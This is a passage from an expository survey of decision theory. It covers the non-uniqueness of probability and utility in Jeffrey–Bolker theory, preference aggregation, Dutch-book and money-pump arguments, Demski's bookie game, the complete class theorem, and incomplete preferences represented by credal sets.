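How much the probabilities and utilities can vary depends on the range of the utilities, since cU + d has to stay positive. In the hiker's first decision, the utilities run from −1 to 1, so any rotation of less than 45 degrees is possible. At 45 degrees, reaching the hut would have a probability of zero.

If there is no limit to how good or how bad propositions can be, c has to be 0, because any other value would make cU + d negative somewhere. The ordering then determines the probability uniquely. Most theories do not allow unbounded utilities, because an agent that could combine prizes and chances at will could construct a gamble with infinite expected utility, such as a 1/2 chance of utility 2, a 1/4 chance of utility 4, a 1/8 chance of utility 8 and so on. Jeffrey's agent cannot construct such a gamble, because each proposition keeps the probability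 it already has.

Utilities that are unbounded in only one direction are less significant, since a suitable choice of c makes them bounded. Broome points out that it is unclear which preferences would be unbounded in both directions. An agent with such preferences cannot have a best or worst proposition, but the same is true of some agents with bounded utilities. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for such preferences, but Broome finds it hard to interpret.

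Savage's theorem yields a unique probability without unbounded utilities because his agent ranks many more things than Jeffrey's does. In the weather example, one could offer the agent a choice between a prize if it is cloudy and the same prize if there is a storm. An agent with the first set of probabilities would be indifferent, while one with the second would bet on cloud. Jeffrey's theory does not require the agent to rank such bets.

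Even so, an ordering of propositions rules out some probabilities. The agent in Herrmann's example prefers the parcel of money to fine weather and fine weather to nuclear war, but prefers "war or fine weather" to "war or the parcel". If the three were equally probable, no utility could produce this ordering, because replacing fine weather with the parcel would raise the average utility.

### Is a prior part of what an agent values?

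One response to these results is to treat probability and utility as two halves of the agent's preferences. On this view, a prior measures how much the agent cares about what happens in each possible world, and there is no further fact about how likely the agent thinks that world is.

There is a parallel in finance. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth one and a half times as much to investors in a slump as in a boom. Ignoring interest, they will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in a slump and 40 cents for one that pays $1 in a boom. They would pay the same prices if they valued a dollar equally in both cases and thought a slump had a probability of 0.6. Analysts use such "risk-neutral" probabilities to price financial contracts without anyone having to believe that events are that likely.

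The parallel is not exact, because it lets the value of a dollar depend on the state of the world. The philosophical paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* explains how much freedom this creates in Savage's theory. We can replace the probability p(s) of each state with almost any other probability q(s) if we multiply the utilities in that state by p(s)/q(s). The products of probability and utility stay the same, so the preferences do too. Savage's probability is therefore unique only if each consequence has the same utility in every state.

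Apart from the unit and zero of utility, Bolker's theorem leaves only the number c to choose, and every alternative probability is the original one reweighted towards or away from what the agent wants. It therefore does not imply that the choice of a prior is arbitrary, or that one could exchange any universal prior over possible environments for any other by adjusting the utilities.

A more basic objection is that preferences may not be the only evidence about what an agent believes. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, compare an agent that fits an expected-utility representation to a bank machine. One could represent the machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his own preferences. A representation theorem would still assign Holmes his old probabilities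 and utilities, which no longer describe his state of mind.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that there is a lot of evidence against the empirical claim that people's beliefs match the probabilities in the theorem. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. Beliefs are also connected to perception, memory and emotion as well as preference. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid one. Meacham and Weisberg think that instead defining belief as whatever number the theorem produces would make the theorem uninteresting, since the number might have little to do with belief in the ordinary sense.

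Joyce's chapter *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* also rejects reducing rational belief to rational desire. Joyce argues that this reduction leads to an unacceptable pragmatism and forces theorists to make implausibly strong assumptions about preferences. His own theorem starts with two rankings of propositions under various suppositions, one by how likely they are and one by how desirable they are, which together yield a unique probability.

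A single judgement of likelihood can remove the freedom in Bolker's theorem. Suppose the agent in the weather example thinks that cloud and storm are equally likely. Since cloud and storm have different utilities, any c other than 0 would give them different probabilities, so c must be 0. A defender of the caring view would have to deny that the judgement is about anything beyond the agent's preferences. That is hard to accept for beliefs about the weather, which depend on what the agent sees, but easier for possible worlds that no evidence could tell apart.

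Preferences can in turn reveal differences in probability that a likelihood ranking does not capture. Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, considers two agents who have the same likelihood ranking of every event formed from three states. One gives the states probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the other 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Their choices differ. The first agent is indifferent between one unit of utility in the first state and three units in the third, while the second would need four units in the third. Elliott proves that under certain conditions the likelihood and preference rankings together determine a unique probability. Several of these conditions, such as evenly spaced utilities, are included only for the proof, and Elliott does not claim that people meet them or ought to.

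Some differences between representations are only a matter of notation. Lyle Zynda pointed out that one can replace every probability p with 9p + 1 and keep the same preferences by changing the rule for evaluating acts to match. The new numbers no longer obey the axioms of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that the change is no more significant than measuring length on an unusual scale, because each old number corresponds to exactly one new number. By the same test, a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation is a real change in belief, since it can give different probabilities to two propositions that were equally probable before.

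### Combining the preferences of several agents

The link between probability and utility also matters when one agent has to act for several others. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the preferences of a group and all its members are coherent, and the group's preferences are also Paretian, then the group's utility is a sum of suitably scaled individual utilities. Paretian means that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and prefers an option if at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Harsanyi assumed that everyone knew the same objective probabilities. According to Broome, later proofs without this assumption showed that the group and its members must agree about probabilities anyway.

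Broome shows that Harsanyi's theorem can fail in Jeffrey's theory, even when the members agree. Suppose Ann and Ben both think that a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a line. Ann gets a utility of 1 if it lands in the right half and −1 otherwise, and Ben gets 1 if it lands in the middle half and −1 otherwise. Let the group's utility be

U = 2(U₁ + U₂) / (4 + U₁ − U₂),

where U₁ is Ann's utility and U₂ is Ben's. This rises whenever either of theirs does, so the group is Paretian. It is also coherent, but its probabilities for the four quarters of the line are 0.25, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375, although Ann and Ben both give each quarter 0.25. No permissible change to the three utilities turns the group's into the sum of the other two.

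In Jeffrey's theory, v, the product of probability and utility, does add up. If the zero of utility is set at the tautology, the group's v is a weighted sum of its members'. This requires only that each member care about something to which the others are indifferent. Broome needs two much stronger assumptions to recover Harsanyi's theorem. Everyone's utilities must be unbounded in both directions, and for every proposition there must be another that is just as good or bad for one person but leaves everyone else indifferent. Broome finds the second implausible. Nearly everyone ranks nuclear war near the bottom, and it is hard to think of something equally bad for one person that nobody else would mind.

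People usually disagree about probabilities, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) examines how a machine should act for two owners who do. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

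A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake cannot carry out this plan. With equal weights it will always split the cake, since 20 is more than 15. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other, if and only if it maximizes

w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂)

for some weights, where each expectation uses that owner's own probabilities. After each observation, the robot has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to it. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, splitting it 20 and giving it to Bob 3.

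The proof treats the weights as the probabilities of an imaginary robot. The robot is unsure whether Alice's or Bob's model of the world is correct, and it has the utility function of whichever of them is right. The weight on Alice is both the robot's probability that she is right and a measure of how much it cares about her. This fits well with the view of a prior as a measure of caring, although Alice and Bob themselves still have ordinary beliefs about the colour of the cake.

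The result assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It is also questionable whether the robot should honour both sets of beliefs, since they cannot both be accurate. If the cake is in fact equally likely to be either colour, the bet gives Alice and Bob 15 each on average, less than the 20 each would get from splitting it. Whatever the colour, their utilities add up to 30 under the bet and 40 under the split.

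Broome discusses an alternative called the ex post approach, which respects people's preferences about final outcomes but not their beliefs about how likely those outcomes are. Under this approach, with equal weights, the robot would split the cake. But the approach requires final consequences like Savage's, which Bolker's axioms rule out.

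## What arguments from sure loss prove about an ordering

Dutch books apply to an agent that already has a price for every bet. Many opinions are less precise. Someone can think rain more likely than snow, or prefer tea to coffee, without having a number in mind. Several authors have asked whether the threat of a sure loss is enough to show that such comparisons must fit a probability and a utility. If it is, some of the structural axioms that Savage and Bolker needed would be unnecessary.

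### Orderings of likelihood

The simplest case is an agent that only compares how likely things are. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, such as five horses that could win a race, and call any set of outcomes an event. Write A ≺ B when the agent thinks A is less likely than B. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) sets out five axioms that de Finetti proposed for such an ordering. The ordering must be complete and transitive. No event may be less likely than the impossible event, and the certain event must be more likely than the impossible one. Adding the same outcomes to two events must not change their order, provided that neither event already contained any of those outcomes.

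Every probability produces an ordering that meets these axioms. De Finetti conjectured that the converse also holds, so that every ordering that meets them comes from some probability. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes. It includes these four comparisons:

{4} ≺ {1, 3}

{2, 3} ≺ {1, 4}

{1, 5} ≺ {3, 4}

{1, 3, 4} ≺ {2, 5}

Suppose some probability fitted all four comparisons, and let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i. The left-hand sides add up to 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, and so do the right-hand sides. But each event on the left is supposed to be less probable than the one on its right, so the left-hand total would have to be smaller than the right-hand total. Therefore no probability fits all four comparisons.

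De Finetti's axioms also allow these comparisons, though this is less obvious. To show it, we can give the outcomes weights of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 and rank events by their total weight. The four pairs above are then tied (6 = 1 + 5, 2 + 5 = 1 + 6, 1 + 10 = 5 + 6 and 1 + 5 + 6 = 2 + 10). The only other ties come from adding the same outcomes to both sides of one of these pairs. No three events have the same weight, so we can break every tie in the direction shown without creating a cycle, and the result meets all five axioms. A counterexample needs at least five outcomes because, according to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), every ordering of this kind on fewer outcomes comes from a probability.

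An agent with the Kraft–Pratt–Seidenberg ordering can lose money for certain. Suppose it holds four tickets, one on each event on the left, and each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. The agent thinks each event on the right is more likely than its counterpart on the left, so it will pay a small fee, say a cent, to exchange each ticket for the one on the right. Both sets of tickets pay $2 in total if the outcome is 1, 3 or 4, and $1 if it is 2 or 5, so the exchanges leave the agent four cents poorer whatever the outcome.

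In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave a simple form of the condition that de Finetti's axioms lack. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard, in *Inferring Probability Comparisons*, call two lists of events of equal length balanced if every outcome appears in as many events on the first list as on the second. Scott's cancellation condition requires that, for any two balanced lists, if no event on the first is more likely than the event in the same position on the second, then the events in each position are equally likely. A complete ordering that ranks the certain event above the impossible one, and nothing below the impossible one, comes from a probability if and only if it meets this condition.

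Cancellation includes transitivity as a special case. If A is no more likely than B, and B no more likely than C, but C is less likely than A, then the lists A, B, C and B, C, A are balanced and violate the condition. The proof that cancellation is sufficient is geometrical. It represents each comparison A ≺ B as a row of numbers, with 1 for each outcome only in B, −1 for each outcome only in A, and 0 for the rest. A probability fits the ordering if it gives every such row a positive weighted total and every row for a tie a total of zero. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes that Scott relied on a theorem about separating hyperplanes. That theorem implies that a suitable probability exists unless some of the rows, perhaps with repetitions, add up to zero. Such rows correspond to a pair of balanced lists that violates cancellation.

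In *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, Icard (2016) proves that an agent is systematically open to dominance if and only if its comparisons cannot be represented by a probability. An agent is open to dominance when it prefers acts that leave it worse off, whatever happens, than other acts would have. Unlike the usual Dutch book argument, Icard's requires the agent only to make comparisons, not to state prices.

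The same ordering can still fit different probabilities. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) gives the example of an agent that compares only A, "not A", the certain event and the impossible event. Probabilities of 2/3 and 3/5 for A produce the same ordering. An agent that can compare bundles of tickets reveals more. With a probability of 2/3 it is indifferent between one ticket on A and two tickets on "not A", and with 3/5 it prefers the two tickets. Some comparison of this kind separates any two different probability functions. If they give A different values, there is a fraction n/m between those values, and only the higher value makes m tickets on A worth more than n dollars.

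### Money pumps

The counterpart of a Dutch book for preferences is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. They prefer the sweeter cup when they can taste a difference and less sugar when they cannot, so they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

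Suppose this person has a cup with one lump. They will exchange it for a cup with three, exchange that for a cup with two, and then pay a little to exchange that for a cup with one. They end up with the cup they started with and less money. The argument assumes that an agent will always pay some fee to get what it strictly prefers. An agent that cares only about things that come in whole units might not have a small enough fee to pay, but Gustafsson suggests that the exploiter could have it accept a small chance of a loss instead.

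An agent that knows which offers are coming can avoid this pump. It foresees that if it accepts the cup with two lumps, it will then pay for the cup with one. It prefers having three lumps to paying a fee for one, so it makes the first exchange, declines the second, and pays nothing.

Gustafsson replies that other money pumps work against agents with foresight. Suppose the agent has the cup with one lump and knows it will get three offers. It can pay a small fee now to keep its cup and end the trading. If it declines, it can exchange the cup for one with two lumps and end the trading there. If it declines that too, it can exchange the cup for one with three lumps. An agent that declines every offer keeps its cup for free. But this agent knows it would accept the third offer, so declining the second means ending up with three lumps. It prefers two lumps to three, so it would accept the second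 offer. Declining the first offer therefore means ending up with two lumps. The agent would rather keep one lump and pay the small fee, so it accepts the first offer.

The agent could also escape by deciding in advance to decline everything and sticking to that decision. Gustafsson argues that this policy, known as resolute choice, has serious problems once it is spelled out.

A similar money pump works against violations of independence. Recall the people who prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person will receive $1 million if a fair coin lands tails. They will pay a small fee to receive a 90% chance of $5 million on tails instead, because that gives them a 45% chance overall. If the coin lands tails, they will pay another fee to exchange the 90% chance for a certain $1 million.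 They end up with what they had at the start, minus two fees if the coin lands tails or one if it lands heads.

This person loses money even if they foresee their later choices. Suppose they hold the 45% chance of $5 million and know that they will be able to exchange it for $1 million if the coin lands tails. They foresee that they will make the exchange, which reduces their prospects to a 50% chance of $1 million. They prefer the 45% chance of $5 million, so they will pay someone to cancel the later offer, although they could simply decline it when it comes. Anyone who objects to this argument has to say that the person may stick to their earlier plan after the coin has landed, which is resolute choice again.

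Gustafsson offers money pumps for the completeness, transitivity and independence axioms of expected utility theory, but for continuity only an argument that is almost a money pump. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the one for independence assumes both. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Money pumping* concludes that an agent is vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that it deviates from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The economist Peter Hammond derives completeness, transitivity and independence from a requirement that plans in decision trees never lead to regrettable consequences. Gustafsson and Armstrong work with lotteries with known probabilities, so they do not explain where an agent's own probabilities should come from. Hammond also obtains subjective probabilities, but only by adding continuity and some further assumptions.

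### Demski's game with a bookie

Demski (2017), in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, tries to justify probability and utility together for an agent that ranks propositions as Jeffrey's does. Given any set of propositions, the agent chooses the one it would most like to be true, or several if it is indifferent between them. Demski then adds money and contracts to these choices. A contract, like the tickets above, pays a fixed sum if some proposition is true. The agent can also hold fractions of a contract or owe one to the bookie. A prospect combines a proposition that the agent can take as given, an amount of money and a collection of contracts.

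Demski makes several assumptions about how the agent chooses between prospects:

- When no money or contracts are involved, it chooses as it did before.
- More money is better, and adding the same sum to every option changes nothing.
- A strict preference survives a small enough fee, but a large enough sum can outweigh any preference.
- The value of a contract does not depend on how much money the agent has or which other contracts it holds.

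The bookie chooses the agent's starting prospect and then makes a series of offers, each a set of prospects that includes the one the agent currently holds. If the agent is indifferent, the bookie decides. After the last offer, the bookie tests propositions to see which contracts pay. If the agent holds A and the bookie tests B, the agent ends up with either "A and B" or "A and not B", unless one of these is a contradiction.

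Demski has to define regret to say when the agent has lost. Suppose the agent holds A and pays $10 for a contract that pays $1 if B is true. The bookie tests B and finds that it is true. Without the trade, the agent would have had the same propositions and $9 more, so it regrets the trade. Suppose instead that the agent pays $1 to exchange A for "A and B". This trade guarantees that the test of B will come out true, so we cannot assume that the agent could have had "A and B" for free.

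Demski therefore uses two rules for regret. If the agent still holds its original proposition when the tests begin, we compare its final prospect with what the starting prospect would have become under the same test results. If it holds a different proposition, it regrets the outcome only if its final prospect is no better than anything the starting prospect could have become. A generalized Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that makes the agent regret every possible course of the game and leaves it strictly worse off in at least one.

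### From regret to expected utility

Demski's first theorem reduces choices from larger sets to comparisons between pairs. An agent that is immune to generalized Dutch books must choose a prospect from a set exactly when it prefers no other prospect in the set to that one. If it chose A from a set containing some B that it preferred to A, a bookie could give it B, let it choose A from the set, and then charge it to change back to B.

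The second theorem is transitivity. Suppose an agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. The bookie starts it with A and offers B. The agent takes B if it prefers B, and if it is indifferent, the bookie decides, so it ends up with B either way. The bookie then offers C, and the agent ends up with C for the same reason. Since the agent strictly prefers A to C, there is a fee small enough that it also prefers A minus the fee to C. The bookie offers that trade, and the agent accepts. It now has A minus the fee, when it could have kept A without paying.

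The third theorem is a version of Jeffrey's averaging axiom. If A and B are incompatible and the agent likes B at least as much as A, then "A or B" must rank no lower than A and no higher than B. If this fails, then by transitivity the agent strictly prefers "A or B" to both A and B, or strictly prefers both of them to "A or B".

Suppose the agent prefers "A or B" to both A and B, and likes B at least as much as A. The bookie starts the agent with B and offers to swap it for "A or B" for a small fee, which the agent pays. The bookie then tests A, so the agent ends up with either A minus the fee or B minus the fee. If the agent had kept B, the test would have left it with B, since A and B are incompatible. It strictly prefers B to either outcome of the trade, because it likes B at least as much as A and would have avoided the fee, so it regrets the trade either way.

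Now suppose the agent prefers both A and B to "A or B". The bookie starts it with "A or B" and offers to exchange that for A for a small fee, which the agent pays. The test of A can only come out true, so the agent ends up with A minus the fee. The starting prospect could have become A or B, both of which are better, so the agent again strictly regrets the trade.

This is weaker than Bolker's axiom, which puts "A or B" strictly between A and B unless the agent is indifferent between them. The stronger version depends on the fourth theorem, which introduces probabilities. Demski defines the probability of A as the amount of money the agent values equally with a contract that pays $1 if A is true. The usual Dutch books then establish the axioms of probability. For example, if A and B are incompatible, a contract on A and a contract on B together pay the same as one contract on "A or B", so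 the bookie can profit from any difference in price.

The theorem also rules out a probability of zero for any proposition except a contradiction. If A is possible but has probability zero, an agent will give away a contract that pays a dollar if A is true. The agent then loses a dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false. An ordinary Dutch book has to make the agent lose in every case, so it cannot rule out such a probability. Hammond's requirement also excludes probabilities of zero.

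The fifth theorem is Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of a disjunction, which Demski writes as

V(A or B) Pr(A or B) = V(A) Pr(A) + V(B) Pr(B).

The published proof has a gap. Suppose A is worth $10 and B is worth nothing, each has probability 1/4, and the agent values "A or B" at $4, although the formula requires $5. The agent owes about $10 if A is true. For a fee, Demski's bookie replaces this debt with one of about $4, due if either A or B is true. The first debt has an expected cost of about $2.50 and the second about $2, so the agent will pay for the exchange. The agent loses money if B is true but saves about $6 if A is true, so the loss is not sure.

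A different trade fills the gap in the argument. Suppose the agent starts with "A or B" and a debt of $10 that is due if A is true. It will end up with A minus $10 if A is true and with B if B is true, and it values both at nothing. But it values "A or B" at $4 and expects the debt to cost it $5, so it values the package at −$1 and will pay 50 cents to exchange it for B. That leaves it worse off than keeping the package would have, whichever of A and B is true. This trade assumes that the agent puts the probability of A at 1/2 once it can take "A or B" as given. A bookie that can also make offers after a test can enforce this with another Dutch book. Demski allows offers only before tests, but does not expect this restriction to matter.

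The sixth theorem shows that these conditions are also sufficient. If an agent ranks propositions by a utility that obeys Jeffrey's formula for some probability with no zeros, it can extend its preferences to money and contracts in a way that makes it immune to generalized Dutch books. It values each combination at the sum of the proposition's utility, the money and the contracts' expected payout. It then accepts no trade that lowers its expected utility. A generalized Dutch book would lower it, because the agent would do worse in at least one outcome and better in none, and every outcome has a positive probability.

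Demski's theorems require neither an atomless algebra nor the impartiality axiom. Their assumption that contracts have independent values plays a similar role to impartiality, because it gives each contract one price regardless of what else the agent holds.

The theorems do not determine which of several probabilities an agent has. The agent in the earlier weather example could price contracts using either of its two pairs of probability and utility and be immune to sure loss. Only its actual contract prices single out one pair.

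### Infinite and infinitely small numbers

The probabilities and utilities in Demski's theorems may be infinite or infinitely small. Bolker's continuity axiom rules this out, but violating that axiom does not by itself expose an agent to a sure loss. For example, an agent might prefer more money to less but refuse to give up a friend's life for any finite sum. These preferences alone do not make it vulnerable to a generalized Dutch book. Representing them requires giving the friend's life a greater utility than any finite sum of money.

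Demski therefore allows infinite and infinitely small amounts of money. This also lets an agent extend any preferences among propositions to prospects without changing those preferences. For example, the agent can compare prospects first by any infinite sums they include, then by its original preferences among the propositions, and finally by ordinary and infinitely small sums. If Demski had allowed only ordinary sums, the assumption that enough money can outweigh any preference would have excluded the friend in the last example from the start.

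Infinitely small probabilities are necessary because no possible proposition may have probability zero. In the example of the dart thrown at a line, let each point it could hit have its own proposition. At most 100 points can have a probability of 1/100 or more, at most 1,000 can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and so on. One could therefore list all the points with a positive real probability one after another. A line has too many points to list this way, so most of them must have a probability that is above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

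The dart therefore no longer has to land on a point of probability zero. But the numbers are even less unique than in Bolker's theorem, because Demski's method assigns values by considering the prospects in an arbitrary order, and a different order can produce significantly different values.

### What the bookie takes for granted

The set-up assumes completeness by requiring the agent to choose at least one prospect from every set. Demski thinks the need to make a choice is a decent justification for this, although an agent that has to choose may still lack a preference. The bookie and the agent also both have full knowledge of logic, so the agent knows which propositions are tautologies, which are contradictions, and whether any two contracts will pay in the same circumstances.

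The game also brings back the impossible options that Jeffrey's theory had avoided, because Demski's bookie offers to exchange rain for sunshine, or fine weather for a war. Demski describes money and contracts as imaginary additions used to question the agent's preferences, and concedes that an agent may find the questions convincing only if they resemble situations it believes in. Demski is also uneasy about how many special assumptions the proofs required, and wonders whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different decision theory.

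The assumption that contracts have independent values is one of the strongest. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that an agent need not value trades separately. Suppose that A and B are incompatible, and that an agent would pay 40 cents for a ticket on A, 40 cents for a ticket on B and 70 cents for a ticket on "A or B". A bookie could sell it the first two tickets for 80 cents, buy the third from it for 70 cents, and make a sure profit of 10 cents. But an agent that already has a ticket on A might want a second ticket less and pay only 30 cents for one on B, in which case the bookie makes nothing.

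*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, a blog post, describes a more extreme case. An agent that has already made a large bet that it will buy no more bets that day may refuse any ticket at almost any price, so we can't infer from its refusal how likely it thinks the ticket is to pay. The reply that Dutch books are meant only to expose an inconsistency, whether or not the agent would lose money, is plausible when an agent gives different values to two identical sets of payments. It does not help when the agent values the sets equally but does not value each as the sum of its parts.

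Demski raises the related problem that the agent considers only the current offer, so it cannot notice that it has been through the same cycle before and stop trading. Demski also contrasts the game with one by the economist John Quiggin, in which every earlier offer stays open. An agent that goes from A to B to C can then return to A for free, so the money pump for transitivity fails, though other pumps still restrict its preferences. Demski thinks it may be better to see the argument as advice to an agent's designer than as an attempt to persuade the agent, but adds that it is unclear why a designer should care about these situations in particular.

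### The complete class theorem

Demski's *Complete Class: Consequentialist Foundations* (2018) instead relies on a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s while studying how to make decisions from data. Wald's approach evaluates an agent's whole policy at once, with no bookie or series of trades, so Schick's objection does not apply.

Suppose there are finitely many states of the world, and each policy has a known utility in each state. The agent may also choose between policies at random, and its utility in each state is then the average over that random choice. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it. The complete class theorem states that every admissible policy maximizes expected utility for at least one probability distribution over the states. Conversely,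 any policy that maximizes expected utility for a distribution that gives every state positive probability is admissible.

In the earlier umbrella decision, carrying the umbrella gives a utility of 6 in the rain and 8 if it stays dry, and leaving it gives 0 and 10. Suppose the agent could also wear a thin coat, with utilities of 2 and 8.5. Neither of the other two options dominates the coat. But if the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to carry the umbrella, it gets an average of 3 in the rain and 9 if it stays dry, which is better than the coat in both states. The coat also doesn't maximize expected utility at any probability of rain. Its expected utility is at least as high as that of carrying the umbrella only if the probability is at most 1/9, and at least as high as that of leaving the umbrella only if the probability is at least 3/7.

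The proof uses the same geometry as Scott's theorem. Each policy is represented by a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each state. Because the agent can randomize, the available points form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. If a policy is admissible, no available point is better in every state, so a flat surface through the policy's point separates the available points from all those that would be better in every state. The slope of this surface determines a nonnegative weight for each state. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are the probabilities that make the policy optimal. Critch and Russell's theorem about a robot with two owners has the same form, with owners in place of states.

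A policy can also specify what to do after each possible observation, such as a weather forecast. If the policy is optimal for some prior, then after any observation that has positive probability under that prior, it specifies an action that is best according to the probabilities conditional on that observation. An agent following the policy therefore acts as if it updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

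The theorem assumes more than Demski's game does. It assumes that the agent already has utilities and values a random choice at the average of the results, so it does not derive expected utility without presupposing part of it. It also assumes that the states are independent of the agent's choice, as Savage's theory does.

A further weakness is that separate decisions may fit different probabilities. Suppose the agent carries the umbrella, and also refuses ten tickets that each cost 0.1 units of utility and pay 1 unit if it rains. Carrying the umbrella makes sense if the probability of rain is at least 1/4, and refusing the tickets makes sense if it is at most 1/10. Each choice is admissible on its own. But if utilities from the two decisions add up, the choices together, as a single policy, give the agent 6 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. Leaving the umbrella at home and buying the tickets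 would have given the agent 9 in both states.

Even a single policy reveals little about the agent's preference ordering. The theorem applies to the policy the agent adopts and does not require the agent to rank the ones it rejects. An agent could avoid every dominated policy and still have no opinion about which of two admissible policies is better.

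## Orderings with gaps and sets of probabilities

An agent may be unable to compare two options, which is different from thinking they are equally good. Its ordering is then incomplete, and no single pair of a probability and a utility can represent it.

### Telling a gap from indifference

Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If the egg then comes with a dollar, an agent that was indifferent will prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, because any improvement breaks a tie. An agent that still has no preference has what philosophers call a preferential gap between the egg and the album. The example comes from *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which the philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote under the name EJT. In symbols, indifference means that both A ≿ B and B ≿ A hold, while a gap means that neither does.

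An agent forced to choose between two options could toss a coin whether it has a gap between them or is indifferent, so its choice does not show which is true. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that a gap must persist through at least some small changes to the options. Otherwise nothing in the agent's behaviour would distinguish a gap from indifference.

We cannot represent a gap by giving both options the same utility. The album would then have the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, so the dollar would add no utility, although the agent prefers having it.

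### Preference by unanimity

Gaps arise naturally if an agent uses several probabilities at once. In the earlier umbrella decision, carrying the umbrella had utility 6 in rain and 8 in dry weather, while leaving it had utility 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Suppose two forecasters put the probability of rain at 0.2 and 0.4, and the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other. The agent can also carry the umbrella and buy a coffee, which gives 0.1 more utility than just carrying the umbrella, whatever the weather.

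| Option | Expected utility if P(rain) = 0.2 | Expected utility if P(rain) = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Carry | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Carry and buy coffee | 7.7 | 7.3 |

If the agent prefers one option to another only when the first is better at both probabilities, it prefers carrying the umbrella with coffee to carrying it without coffee. It has a gap between leaving the umbrella and carrying it, and adding coffee to carrying it does not close the gap. An improvement of more than 0.4 would, because carrying the umbrella would then be better than leaving it at both probabilities.

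A unanimity representation is a set of probability–utility pairs such that A ≿ B if and only if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every pair. If only the probabilities vary, they form a credal set. For the egg and the album, the utilities may have to vary instead, since the agent could be certain what each option involves and still be unable to compare them.

Robert Aumann began the study of orderings with gaps in 1962, for lotteries with known probabilities. He thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Without it, he could still find a utility function that gives A a higher number than B whenever the agent prefers A. But the function may also give A a higher number when the agent cannot compare the two, so we cannot tell from it where the gaps are. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using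 a set of utility functions. The agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B.

Truman Bewley kept a single utility and let the probabilities vary. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni et al., 2009) extends his theorem to infinitely many states. The agent ranks acts that yield a lottery in each state. Its ordering must be transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state must be at least as good overall. The ordering must be complete only for acts whose results do not depend on the state, so the agent may be unsure about the weather but must be able to compare chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, its ordering meets these conditions if and only if it has a unanimity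 representation with one utility function and a closed, convex credal set, which is unique. In the umbrella example, this set contains every probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.4. Including the probabilities between the two forecasts does not change the ordering, because an option that is better at both forecasts is also better at every probability between them.

In 1995 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane let probabilities and utilities vary together. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) explains that if one only drops completeness from the usual preference axioms, the set that represents the ordering can include members for which the value of a prize depends on the state. At least one member must be an ordinary probability–utility pair, but ensuring that all of them are requires strengthening the axiom that prizes have the same value in every state.

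An agent that only compares how likely events are can also have gaps in its ordering. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, adapt Scott's cancellation condition to this case. Suppose each state appears equally often in two lists of events when the last pair is counted several times, and every other event on the first list is at least as likely as its counterpart on the second. Then the last event on the second list must be at least as likely as the last one on the first. Any complete ordering that satisfies ordinary cancellation meets this condition. For an incomplete ordering, it is an extra requirement that makes the agent fill a gap when its other comparisons leave only one answer. With finitely many states, this axiom and three basic ones are necessary and sufficient for some credal set to represent the ordering by unanimity. More than one credal set may represent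 the same ordering, just as more than one probability may represent a complete ordering.

### The worst-case rule

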